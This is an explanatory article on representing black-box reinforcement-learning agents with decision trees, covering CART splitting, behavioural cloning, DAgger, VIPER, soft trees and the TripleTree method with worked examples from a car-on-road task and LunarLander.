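# Decision trees as interpretable representations of black-box agents and their environments

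## What is a tree representation of a black-box agent?

A tree representation of an agent is a decision tree fitted to records of the agent's behaviour, so that a person can look up what the agent does in which situations. An agent is any system that repeatedly observes a state and chooses an action, such as a program that steers a car or lands a spacecraft. The environment is everything that determines the next state and the reward after an action. Many agents now learn by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error for a numerical reward, and store the result in a deep neural network, which nobody can read like a set of instructions. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022), people who do not understand how an agent works find it hard to step in when they should, or to trust that it will act safely.

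A decision tree is a much simpler object, a nested series of if-then tests that ends in a prediction. Researchers who fit a tree to an agent treat the agent as a black box, recording its inputs and outputs without using its internal workings. The simplest trees predict only the agent's next action. A tree can also estimate how well the agent tends to do from a given situation and where it goes next. Bewley's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, builds its approach on trees that include these estimates.

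### A car on a straight road

The usual mathematical description of an agent in its environment is the Markov decision process. In *TRIPLETREE*, Bewley and Lawry (2020) test their method on a very small one, in which a car drives along a straight road with a wall at each end. The state consists of the car's position, from 0 at the left wall to 3 at the right, and its speed, from −0.1 to 0.1, where a negative speed means that the car is moving left. At every time step the agent chooses an acceleration of either 0.001 or −0.001. For a car moving right, these amount to accelerating and braking. The agent then receives a reward, which is always a single number. On the open road, the reward is proportional to how fast the car is moving in either direction. Hitting a wall brings a fixed reward or penalty and ends the episode, which is one run of the task.

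The step from one state to the next is a transition. In the road example it follows from simple arithmetic, but in general it can involve chance, so the formalism gives a probability for each possible next state. Those probabilities may depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this Markov property as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. Position alone would not be enough, because a car at 2.5 could be moving toward the right wall or away from it. Position and speed together include everything in the car's past that affects its future.

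The boundary between agent and environment is partly a matter of choice. The chapter assigns whatever the agent cannot change at will to the environment, so a robot's motors usually fall outside the agent. One exercise applies this to a human driver, whose actions might be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to drive. A tree fitted to a driving log depends on this choice, since a tree that predicts destinations would have very little in common with one that predicts pedal movements, even for the same journeys.

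A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from states. Formally it assigns a probability to each action in each state, though many policies simply pick the same action every time. The return is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode, usually with discounting, so that later rewards count for less. If r₀ is the reward for the current action, r₁ the next one and so on, the discounted return is

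r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Bewley and Lawry set it to 0.99. In one version of their road both walls carry a penalty of 100, and a crash 18 steps ahead then enters the sum as −100 × 0.99¹⁸, or about −83.5.

The value of a state is the expected discounted return from that state onward under a given policy, so it depends on the policy as well as the state. For example, a car at position 2.5 with a speed of 0.02 hits the wall in about 18 steps if its policy is to keep accelerating, which gives the state a value close to −83.5. If its policy is to brake at once, the car stops after about 20 steps and uses only 0.2 of the 0.5 left before the wall, so the same state can have a good value.

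An observer who does not know the rules of the road can still estimate a state's value by averaging the returns that followed each visit to it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes this procedure and explains that the average converges on the state's value as visits accumulate. The method fails when position and speed are continuous, because a car hardly ever passes through exactly the same state twice. The observer then has to pool similar states, and a decision tree is one way to decide which states to pool.

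### What the observer records

The tree is built from a log in which the observer records the state, action and reward at each time step, in order, and marks where episodes begin and end. The order matters because the return from a given step depends on later rewards, and the car's movement is the difference between one state and the next. Shuffling the log would preserve only the pairing of each state with its action and immediate reward.

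Under what Bewley and Lawry call the black-box assumption, the observer has this log but no access to the internal structure of the agent or the environment. The observer therefore cannot see the network's weights, any value estimates the agent computes, or the equations the simulator uses to move the car. Because the procedure uses only the log, it works the same way whether the policy came from reinforcement learning, optimal control, simulated evolution or an engineer who wrote it by hand.

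The assumption is still stricter than it may seem. Someone has to log the reward, which is easy in a simulator but less straightforward for a car on a public road. The state also has to be a list of numbers that each mean something to a person, such as a position or an angle. An agent that works from camera images doesn't meet this condition until someone has turned the images into features. Bewley and Lawry acknowledge that they skip this step, which they consider challenging.

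Bewley and Lawry also concede that purely behavioural analysis is "inherently limited", and cite Noam Chomsky's 1959 review of B. F. Skinner's *Verbal Behavior*, a well-known attack on the idea that stimuli and responses alone can explain language. Two quite different mechanisms in an agent can produce the same log. The log also omits situations that never came up. If every recorded episode starts with a slow car in the middle of the road, the log may contain no car at full speed near a wall. Milani and colleagues similarly note that any model that learns to imitate an agent from examples may be unreliable in novel situations. Bewley and Lawry defend their approach on practical grounds. Building trust in a safety-critical system and checking its performance do not always require an account of its mechanism, and for modern deep networks such an account is often missing or out of reach.

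### Thresholds and boxes

A decision tree sorts states by comparing one feature at a time with a fixed number, called a threshold. A small tree for the road might first test whether position is below 1.5. If so, it predicts "accelerate". If not, it tests whether speed is below 0.02, and predicts "accelerate" if it is and "brake" if it isn't. The three end points are called leaves, and each leaf holds the prediction for all the states that reach it.

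On a chart with position along the bottom and speed up the side, those three sets of states are rectangles. This holds for any tree whose tests each use a single feature. Each test cuts the space at a right angle to its feature's axis, and a state reaches a leaf only if it passes every test on the way down. Together, those tests give each feature a lower limit, an upper limit, both or neither. The result is a rectangle with two features, a box with three, and a "hyperrectangle" with eight, which is impossible to picture but can still be written as a list of limits. The boxes never overlap, and together they cover every possible state.

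Boxes at the edge of the data extend indefinitely, so a tree makes predictions even for a car far outside anything in the log, without any sign that the data doesn't support them. *Decision Trees*, the guide to trees in the Python library scikit-learn, describes their predictions as piecewise constant and warns that they extrapolate poorly.

### How CART chooses a split

The standard way to grow such a tree is CART (classification and regression trees), which Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published in 1984. It starts with the whole log in one group. It tries every feature and every useful threshold, measures how mixed the recorded outcomes would be in the two resulting groups, and keeps the split that leaves them least mixed. It then splits each group the same way until it reaches a depth limit or the groups become too small to divide.

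The measure of mixture is the impurity. For a choice among separate actions, CART commonly uses the Gini impurity,

1 − Σp²

where p is the share of each action in the group and the sum runs over all actions. A group with only one action has an impurity of 0.

Suppose the log holds ten observations of a car that is moving right. The agent accelerated at positions 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.9, and braked at 1.7, 2.2, 2.5 and 2.8. That makes six "accelerate" and four "brake", and the impurity is 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48. A split at position 1.5 puts five accelerations and no braking on the left, with an impurity of 0. On the right it leaves one acceleration and four brakings, with an impurity of 1 − (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.32. Each side holds half of the observations, so the weighted average is 0.16, and the split has lowered the impurity by 0.32. Two of the other candidates do less well:

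| Threshold on position | Left (accelerate / brake) | Right (accelerate / brake) | Weighted impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 6 / 4 | – | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 4 | 0.34 |
| 1.5 | 5 / 0 | 1 / 4 | 0.16 |
| 2.0 | 6 / 1 | 0 / 3 | 0.17 |

The splits at 1.5 and 2.0 have such similar scores that one more observation can change which one CART chooses. If we add an acceleration at position 1.8, the split at 1.5 scores about 0.24 and the split at 2.0 scores about 0.16. CART would now split at 2.0 instead of 1.5, and everything below that split would change too. The scikit-learn documentation lists this instability as a known fault of trees, since small variations in the data can produce a completely different tree. A threshold in a fitted tree is therefore weaker evidence about the agent than its exact value suggests, at least until someone has refitted the tree on new data and got roughly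 the same value.

The search is also greedy. It takes the best split available at each point and never revisits it, even when a worse first split would have allowed better ones later. Finding the best possible tree is NP-complete under several definitions of "best", so no known method is fast on large problems, and people accept the greedy result. A tree that keeps splitting will eventually fit chance patterns in its log, and it may become too big to follow long before that. Ringer and Tokic (2026) argue in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that an interpretable policy must be compact enough for a person to read and simulate, and that explicit form alone is not enough.

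For numerical outcomes, such as a throttle setting or an estimate of value, CART replaces the Gini impurity with the variance, the average squared distance from the group's mean. Throttle settings of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16, and a split that separates the low pair from the high pair reduces the variance within each group to 0. Each leaf then predicts the mean of its observations instead of the most common action. With either measure, CART favors splits that put similar observations in the same box. If two observations are drawn at random from a group, with replacement, Gini impurity is the chance that they show different actions, and variance is half their average squared difference.

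### Similarity as a basis for concepts

Bewley and Lawry take this search for resemblance from Peter Gärdenfors, whose theory of conceptual spaces treats observations as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as size or temperature. In his theory, the building blocks of thought are convex regions of that space, each containing similar observations. A region is convex if it contains every point between any two of its points. For example, if two shades both count as red, so does every shade between them. Bewley and Lawry apply the idea to the agent's state space and look for regions where the agent behaves predictably, so that a person can reason about a few dozen regions instead of the thousands of separate states in the log. Their tree, TripleTree, measures similarity by action, value and movement together.

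A decision tree produces boxes with sides parallel to the axes. These boxes fit the theory rather neatly under the Manhattan metric, which measures distance by adding up the differences along each dimension. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018) shows that what counts as convex depends on how one measures distance, and that under the Manhattan metric these boxes are the only convex sets.

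The same line of work also shows a weakness of boxes. *A Comprehensive Implementation of Conceptual Spaces* (2017) uses the example of the concepts of child and adult in a space of age and height. Older children are taller, so the natural region for "child" is a slanted oval, and a rectangle around it loses the connection between age and height. Driving has the same problem, because when a car must start to brake depends on both its position and its speed. A sensible driver's rule would be a curve across the chart of position and speed, which the tree can only approximate with a staircase of small boxes. Someone who reads the tree leaf by leaf could easily miss the single rule behind them. The states in which an agent brakes also need not form one convex region, since several separate leaves can carry the same action. Conceptual spaces give a reason to try boxes, but they are a theory of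 human concepts and offer no evidence that the boxes in a particular tree match any concept a person would use.

### Surrogates, and agents that are trees

A tree that a researcher fits to an existing agent is a surrogate. *ORCAID* (2026) describes the task as learning a small model whose actions are close to those of a given neural network policy. The network still controls the agent, and the tree describes the network's policy. The alternative is to train an agent whose policy is a tree from the start, so there is no network to explain. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which has the same title as an earlier survey by Milani and colleagues, lists 17 works that fit a decision tree as a surrogate and 10 that learn a tree as the policy itself.

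A reader can conclude more from a tree that is the agent's policy than from a surrogate. If the policy is a tree and one leaf reads "brake above speed 0.02", the agent always brakes above that speed in the region the leaf covers. In a surrogate, the same leaf means that the agent mostly did so in the log. Milani and colleagues write that with a surrogate, "the explanation is still the approximated model, not the original policy". If an engineer then replaces the network with the surrogate tree, the tree becomes the agent and its rules hold by construction, though the car may drive worse than before.

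### The LunarLander task

An example with two features and two actions is easy to follow but too simple to be a strong test. Experiments with agent trees repeatedly use a harder task, LunarLander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the documentation of the current version, lists eight state features: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, angle, rate of rotation, and two yes-or-no values for whether each leg is touching the ground. Each episode starts with the craft at the top of the screen, where it gets a random push, and ends when it crashes, drifts out of view or comes to rest.

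The agent controls a main engine, which slows the fall, and side engines, which turn and shift the craft. In the simpler version it has four actions: fire the main engine, fire the left engine, fire the right engine, or do nothing. In the continuous version it sets two throttles between −1 and 1, one for the main engine and one for the side engines. The agent earns 100 points for a safe landing and loses 100 for a crash. It also gets smaller rewards for being near the pad, slow and upright, and 10 points for each leg on the ground. It loses 0.3 points for each frame it fires the main engine and 0.03 for each frame it fires a side engine. An episode that scores 200 or more counts as a solution.

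The features suit a tree because ones like "vertical velocity" and "left leg on the ground" are easy to understand. According to the documentation, however, the units are not consistent across features, so one cannot compare the thresholds in a tree directly. The throttles also have dead zones. The main engine stays off at every setting below 0, and the side engines stay off between −0.5 and 0.5. Settings of −0.9 and −0.1 on the main throttle therefore have the same effect, but variance treats them as far apart. A tree that CART grows on the raw numbers may use some of its splits to separate settings that have the same effect on the lander.

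## How is a tree trained to copy an agent's actions?

The most direct method is to pair each state in the log with the action the agent chose there, then run CART on the pairs. Researchers call this behavioural cloning. It turns imitation into an ordinary prediction problem, in which a good tree predicts the agent's action from the state with few errors. The method doesn't use rewards or the order of the log.

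How much a good score on the log matters depends on how the tree is used. If the network keeps driving the car and an engineer only uses the tree to look up what the network tends to do, every lookup starts from a state the network reached, so a tree that is right in 99% of those states gives the engineer a wrong answer 1% of the time. That error rate may no longer hold if the tree drives the car itself, or if someone uses it to predict a whole journey, because each of the tree's actions then helps determine the next state.

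### How small errors compound

If a tree picks the wrong action at 1% of steps, independently of what came before, its chance of making no mistakes is about 37% over 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 5% over 300. A single mistake may be harmless, but it can lead to a situation missing from the tree's training data. For example, a tree that brakes slightly too late can bring a fast car close to a wall, and the data contains no observations from there if the agent always brakes in time. The tree's error rate there may be far above 1%, so the first mistake makes others more likely.

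Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. They give each step a cost between 0 and 1, and write T for the number of steps. If a copy makes mistakes at a rate ε on the states in the agent's own record, its total cost can exceed the agent's by as much as

T²ε

The bound contains T² because the first mistake can come at any of the T steps, with probability about ε at each, and can then spoil up to T later steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100, which is also the highest possible total cost, so matching 99% of the recorded actions guarantees nothing about the total cost. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound. The bound is tight because the extra cost does grow this way on some problems.

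A better bound is available if ε is the error rate on the states that the copy itself reaches. The extra cost is then at most

uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the original agent takes over again straight afterwards. If a slip never costs more than 1, the same numbers give a limit of 1 instead of 100.

But u isn't always small. In the road example, a car moving at 0.02 needs about 0.2 of road to stop. One extra step of acceleration does almost no harm at position 2.5, because the agent can still brake, but at about 2.8 it makes the crash certain. When a mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u grows in proportion to T, and the second bound is no better than the first.

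Later theory has narrowed the gap between the two approaches. Foster, Block and Misra (*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, 2024) analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a copy more heavily the less probability it gave to the agent's actual action. They proved that, for deterministic agents that use the same rule at every time step, cloning from records alone can also limit the error to linear growth in the length of the task. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy's shortfall did not grow as the episodes got longer.

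Foster and colleagues' main results assume that the set of policies under consideration contains the agent's own policy. This is plausible when one neural network copies another, but a tree with eight leaves will hardly ever match a network exactly, and the choice of training states affects where it errs. They leave a thorough study of such mismatches to others, but say that interactive training may still help, partly because of the limits on what a copy can represent. Their result therefore weakens the older claim that cloning is bound to fail on long tasks, but still leaves a case for interactive training with small trees.

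### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' own remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which trains the copy on states that the copy reaches. It works as follows:

1. Let the agent act, record its states and actions, and train a first copy on them.
2. Let the copy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the agent which action it would have chosen in each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones, and train a new copy on the whole set.
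5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, and keep the copy that does best in validation.

In step 2, the agent may choose the actions some of the time, which keeps a poor early tree from filling the dataset with states that a better tree would never visit.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, by training a simple linear controller to copy a human expert, steering from a small image of the track. The track floats in space, so a kart that leaves it falls. Cloning did not improve as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no examples of recovering from a mistake. DAgger collected one lap of about 1,000 observations per round, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off.

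In the second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles, a position its training data didn't cover. DAgger added those positions to the data, and later controllers learned to get free.

DAgger's guarantee requires a no-regret learner, meaning one whose average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Strongly convex losses provide this property, but CART, which chooses its splits greedily, does not. Even with a no-regret learner, ε in the bound is the error of the best permitted policy, and this error may stay large if only very small trees are permitted.

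### The same loop with trees

Ross and colleagues used linear controllers, so their results don't show how much the loop helps a tree. *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (2023), a preprint, compares three ways of collecting training data for trees on seven control tasks. The first records the agent. The second picks states at random from a box around the recorded ones and asks the agent for its action in each. The third, which is close to DAgger, starts from the agent's record, lets the best tree so far act, has the agent label the states the tree visits, and refits. Each method used 30,000 observations in total and was tested at every tree depth from 1 to 10, with ten repetitions.

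The preprint also tests ordinary CART trees against trees with oblique splits, which compare a weighted sum of several features with a threshold. On the chart of position and speed, an oblique split is a slanted line, so it can replace some of the staircase of splits that CART needs for a braking rule. The numbers below are the smallest depths at which a tree solved the task, and "none" means no tree up to depth 10 did.

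| Task | CART, agent's record | CART, iterative | Oblique, agent's record | Oblique, random states | Oblique, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| MountainCar | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Pendulum | none | 7 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| LunarLander | none | none | none | 2 | 2 |
| CartPole swing-up | none | none | none | none | 7 |

Passive records can overrepresent a few similar states. In Pendulum, for example, the agent swings the pendulum upright within moments and holds it there for the rest of the episode, so the log has thousands of nearly identical upright states and very few from the swing. Sampling states at random fixes this, but it includes states that never occur. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the neural network made odd decisions in a corner of the state space that no episode ever visited, and trees fitted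 to random states reproduced them.

Only the iterative method solved all seven tasks, but better data was not enough for LunarLander. Every CART tree failed there, whatever data it was trained on, while an oblique tree of depth 2 succeeded. The method is also slow, with a full run on MountainCar taking about 850 seconds, compared with 85 using the agent's record alone, mostly because the procedure keeps testing trees in the simulator. Some trees scored higher than the agents they copied, which the preprint attributes to the trees having fewer degrees of freedom and so generalising better. However, each oblique tree was the one with the highest return out of ten, so its performance reflects selection on reward as well as imitation.

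### VIPER: weighting the states that matter

DAgger gives equal weight to every disagreement between the tree and the agent. In many states, however, the choice of action makes little difference, and a small tree has too few splits to use on those states. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which gives more weight to states where a wrong action loses more reward.

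It relies on action values. The value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and then follows its usual policy. VIPER gives each state the weight

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

which is the value of the agent's own choice minus the value of the worst action available. If the agent always picks the action it values most, this is the gap between its best and worst action values.

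Take two states with two actions each. In the first, the action values are 10 and 9.9, so the weight is 0.1. In the second, they are 10 and −90, so the weight is 100 and a mistake is 1,000 times worse. Suppose the log contains 999 states of the first kind and one of the second, all in the same leaf, and the two kinds need different actions. Ordinary CART chooses the leaf's action by majority vote, so it picks the one that suits the 999 and loses 100 in value in the remaining state. The opposite choice would lose only 999 × 0.1, or 99.9, so the single state slightly outweighs the other 999.

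VIPER applies the weights without changing CART. In each round, it collects states as DAgger does, then samples a new training set from the accumulated data, drawing each observation with probability proportional to its weight. CART grows a tree on that sample. At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in cross-validation.

The weight is based on the worst possible mistake, so it can be too high when there are more than two actions. If the actions' values are 10, 9.9 and −90, the state gets a weight of 100, even if the only mistake a tree is likely to make is to confuse the first two actions, which lowers the value by only 0.1.

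Bastani and colleagues justify the weighting with a theorem about Q-DAgger, a version of the method for policies with a convex loss. With enough rounds, and with high probability, at least one of the resulting policies has a total cost within

Tε + a small remainder

of the agent's. Here ε is the lowest weighted error that any policy of the permitted kind achieves, averaged over the states visited in all rounds, and the number of rounds needed grows roughly with T². The factor u has gone from the formula, but the danger it stood for is still there, because the weights inside ε are large in critical states. What the theorem adds is credit for accuracy where it counts. The bound stays linear in T if the copy is right in the critical states, whereas DAgger's bound charges the full u for every mistake.

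DAgger's theorem does not extend to decision trees. A tree's loss isn't convex, and Bastani and colleagues state that no online learning algorithm gives trees the guarantee that DAgger's proof requires. VIPER is therefore a heuristic modelled on DAgger, and the evidence for it is experimental.

In the best known of these, the agent was a deep Q-network that played Atari Pong from images and got a perfect score of 21. The tree instead used a short list of numbers, such as the positions and velocities of the ball and paddle. A tree can therefore copy an agent that uses different inputs, as long as someone can describe each situation both ways. VIPER ran for 80 rounds of 10 games and produced a tree with 769 nodes that also scored 21. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459.

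A tree with one test and two leaves earned the full reward of 200 on a version of cart-pole, in which a cart has to balance a pole. The tree for the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes. Nobody could read a tree that large, or even the one for Pong. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees whose safety properties a computer could prove, and size matters less for that.

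These results date from 2018, and later work has also tried to learn tree policies directly. *SPOT* (2025) describes one method that rewrites the task so that any optimal solution corresponds to a decision tree, then solves the rewritten task with ordinary deep reinforcement learning. An engineer who wants a good tree controller and has no network to explain might prefer this approach.

### Weights from recorded returns

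VIPER's weights come from the agent's action values, but returns in the log can also show what matters. Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, tried this with data from Norther, a 370-megawatt wind farm off the Belgian coast. A wind farm sells its power in advance based on a forecast, and pays or receives a price for any deviation, settled every 15 minutes. It can save money by producing less when the grid has a surplus. This is difficult because the price is known only afterwards, and a farm of this size can shift it.

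Bruninx and colleagues trained a neural network agent in a simulator built from real market and turbine data, using the first 18 months of 2022 and 2023, and tested it on the last six. They then trained a simpler model to copy the agent's actions by minimising the squared difference between the two models' actions. Unlike the usual method, theirs multiplied each squared difference by a weight that rises with the return recorded for that period.

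Raw returns were a poor basis for the weights. In some periods every controller loses money, for instance when the forecast is too high and the price is positive, so a low return is weak evidence about the action. The weights therefore use the agent's extra profit over a standard controller that reacts only when the price crosses a threshold. This is closer to VIPER's idea because it compares the agent's choice with an alternative in similar conditions.

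The copy in this study was an explainable boosting machine rather than a decision tree. It adds up learned curves for single features and maps for pairs of features, each of which a person can plot. Trees of depth 2 and 3, without weights, were the baseline. In the table, costs are in euros per megawatt of capacity per settlement period, and R² is the share of the variation in the agent's actions that the copy reproduces.

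| Controller | Average cost | Saving against no control | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.22 | – | – |
| Price threshold | 1.47 | 54% | – |
| Tree, depth 2 | 1.21 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Tree, depth 3 | 0.75 | 77% | 0.45 |
| Boosting machine, all effects | 0.36 | 89% | 0.61 |
| Boosting machine, expert's selection | 0.63 | 80% | 0.57 |
| The same, with value weights | 0.58 | 82% | 0.57 |
| Original agent | 0.21 | 93% | – |

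Very little of the headline 82% saving comes from the weights. They lowered the average cost from 0.63 to 0.58, or by almost 8%, and did not change R². As one would hope, the copy earned more without matching the agent more closely overall. But the gain is modest and comes from one six-month simulated test of one wind farm, and Bruninx and colleagues did not try the weights on a tree. A shallow tree also did rather well, with a depth-3 tree recovering more than three quarters of the cost.

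### Soft decision trees

Some researchers make the tree more flexible instead of changing its training data. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, replaced the yes-or-no test at each node with a probability. Each node computes a weighted sum of all the input features plus a constant, using learned weights, and an S-shaped function converts the result into the probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers. Because the tree's output varies smoothly with its weights, training can adjust them all together by gradient descent, as in a neural network, instead of choosing splits greedily one at a time.

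Frosst and Hinton worked on classification, and Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to agents. They distilled a soft tree from a deep network that played a Mario benchmark and inspected the weights at each node to see which features led to which actions. They describe the results as preliminary steps.

The weighted sums make these trees hard to read. In a CART tree for LunarLander, a node might test whether the vertical velocity is below some number, which a person can picture. A soft node combines all eight features, which don't share consistent units, so a large weight need not mean an important feature. To follow one path through three nodes, a reader has to interpret 24 weights. Hard oblique splits have the same drawback, including those that keep the LunarLander tree in the 2023 preprint shallow.

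Soft trees add a second difficulty, because a state reaches every leaf with some probability and the prediction is an average over all of them. For a tree of depth 8, that average involves 255 nodes. Frosst and Hinton avoid this by using only the most probable leaf, so an explanation needs just the eight nodes on its path. They found that averaging was only marginally more accurate on their data. The loss of accuracy was much larger when Bruninx and colleagues tested soft trees on the wind farm. At depth 3, the averaged prediction had an R² of 0.56, but using only the most probable leaf lowered it to 0.27, below the 0.45 of an ordinary tree.

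Weighted splits are nevertheless common. Of the 17 works that Saulières lists as using a tree as a surrogate, seven use linear functions of the features at the nodes. Four others keep simple tests and change the features, for example by first turning a game's image into a list of objects and their positions. This keeps each test readable, but someone has to choose the right objects.

### What access each method needs

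The methods differ in how much access the agent's owner must grant. The least demanding methods need only records of what the agent did. Others need to query the agent, which means giving it a state the observer has chosen and getting back an action. VIPER also needs the agent's value estimates.

| Method | What it needs from the agent | Does the unfinished tree collect data? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Recorded states and actions | No |
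| Cloning weighted by returns | Recorded states, actions and rewards | No |
| Random sampling | Its action in any state | No |
| DAgger and iterative sampling | Its action in any state | Yes |
| VIPER | Its action in any state, plus action values or action probabilities | Yes |

Querying the agent is easy when it is a network on the observer's own computer. It is difficult when the agent is a human driver, who would have to judge thousands of situations after the fact, and impossible when only a log remains. The last column is a separate obstacle because DAgger and VIPER put a half-trained copy in control, which is fine in a simulator but could be very dangerous in a real car.

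Many reinforcement-learning methods don't calculate action values and train only a policy that gives each action a probability. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability in place of the value. This substitution comes from a theory in which an agent's preference for an action grows exponentially with the action's value. If an agent doesn't fit the theory, the weight may measure how strongly it prefers one action rather than how much depends on the choice.

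*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that uses a network's internal structure to extract a decision tree in polynomial time, faster than the best known methods for learning trees from data or queries. Black-box methods can't use this structure, and the paper deals with classifiers, not agents.

VIPER doesn't use the network's parameters, but it needs more than observations of the agent's behaviour, and it would not be possible under Bewley and Lawry's black-box assumption. The weight it gives a state depends on the value of the worst action there. An observer with only a log could try to estimate action values from the recorded returns, but if the agent always takes the same action in a given state, the log contains no return for any other action.

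## How can one tree record actions, value and movement together?

A tree that copies an agent's actions shows an engineer the agent's next move, but not how well the car is doing or where it is heading. In the version of the road where both walls carry a penalty of 100, a car moving right at 0.02 needs about 0.2 of road to stop. If it brakes at position 2.75, it stops in time, but if it brakes at 2.85, it hits the wall about 10 steps later. The value is close to 0 at the first position and about −90 at the second. The agent should brake at both, because discounting means a later crash is penalized less than an early one. Separating the two positions therefore doesn't help a tree predict actions, and its leaves have no place to record the difference anyway.

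An action on its own can also be puzzling. On another version of the road, the agent earns reward for speed, and the right wall carries neither reward nor penalty. When the car can no longer avoid that wall, the optimal agent accelerates to collect as much reward as it can before the episode ends. On Bewley and Lawry's chart of the agent's actions, these states appear as an isolated patch of "accelerate", which a reader who saw only the actions could easily mistake for a fault.

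These limits apply both to trees trained by plain behavioural cloning and to the action-only trees that Bewley, Lawry and Richards fitted to black-box policies in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (2020). Bewley and Lawry attribute the limits to how researchers build such trees and what they store in them, not to decision trees themselves. Their TripleTree, presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2021, is a variant of CART. Each leaf records the agent's usual action, an estimate of value, the average change in state, and the leaves the agent tends to enter next.

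### Two quantities to add to the log

Before the tree grows, TripleTree calculates a value estimate and a state change for every record. The value estimate is the discounted return that the agent actually collected from that record onward. The easiest way to compute it is to start at the end of the episode and work backward, since each estimate equals the current reward plus γ times the next estimate. Suppose the last three rewards before a crash are 0.012, 0.011 and −100, and γ is 0.99. Starting from the crash, the estimates are

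−100

0.011 + 0.99 × (−100) = −98.989

0.012 + 0.99 × (−98.989) ≈ −97.987

The state change is the next state minus the current one, which Bewley and Lawry call a derivative. For the car that brakes at 2.75, position increases by 0.02 and speed falls by 0.001. The subtraction must not cross between episodes, because the next record belongs to a new car in a different place and the difference would show a jump that never happened.

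Both quantities come directly from the log, so the black-box assumption still holds. Once the tree has grown, each leaf averages them over its records.

### Three impurities in one score

TripleTree tries the same candidate splits as CART but measures three impurities for each. For actions it uses the Gini impurity or the variance, as CART does, and for value it uses the variance of the value estimates. For movement it takes the variance of the change in each feature, divides it by the standard deviation of that feature's changes over the whole log, and adds up the results. Bewley and Lawry compare this sum to one from ecology by De'Ath (2002), who used similar trees to relate species to their environments.

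The three impurities are on very different scales. On the road with penalties of 100, the variance of the value estimates can run into the hundreds or more, while the Gini impurity for two actions never exceeds 0.5. Without a common scale, value would decide almost every split. TripleTree therefore divides each reduction in impurity by the impurity of the whole log before any split. The score of a candidate is

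θ₁ × (action gain) + θ₂ × (value gain) + θ₃ × (state-change gain)

where each gain is the reduction after this division, and the weights θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are numbers that the observer chooses. Bewley and Lawry tried other ways to combine the gains and settled on this sum as a good compromise between simplicity, robustness and flexibility.

Suppose the tree can split either at position 1.5 or at speed 0.05. The position split does more to separate the actions, and the speed split does more to separate high values from low ones:

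| | Split at position 1.5 | Split at speed 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Action gain | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Value gain | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| State-change gain | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Score with θ = [1, 0, 0] | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Score with θ = [1/3, 1/3, 1/3] | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Score with θ = [0.2, 0.6, 0.2] | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The tree splits first on position if the observer cares only about actions, and on speed if the observer weights actions, value and state change equally. The two splits tie when actions have a weight of 0.4 and value and state change have 0.3 each. Equal weighting is close to that point, so a modest change in the weights can change the first split and everything below it.

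Weights of [0, 1, 0] produce a model of value alone, and weights of [0, 0, 1] produce a model of how the state moves. Only the proportions matter, so [1, 1, 1] gives the same tree as [1/3, 1/3, 1/3]. The weights affect only where the tree splits, so a tree grown for actions alone can still store a mean value in each leaf, though that mean may be taken over both safe and doomed cars.

### Which leaf to split next

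CART works depth-first, finishing one branch before starting the next. If the number of leaves is capped, this could use all of them on one side of the tree. TripleTree instead splits whichever current leaf has the highest total impurity, which is the number of records in the leaf times a weighted sum of its three impurities. The weights are the same θ, and each impurity is again relative to that of the whole log. For example, a leaf with 5,000 records and a combined impurity of 0.2 scores 1,000, while a more mixed leaf with 200 records and a combined impurity of 0.9 scores 180, so TripleTree splits the larger leaf first. It continues splitting until it reaches the limit on leaves.

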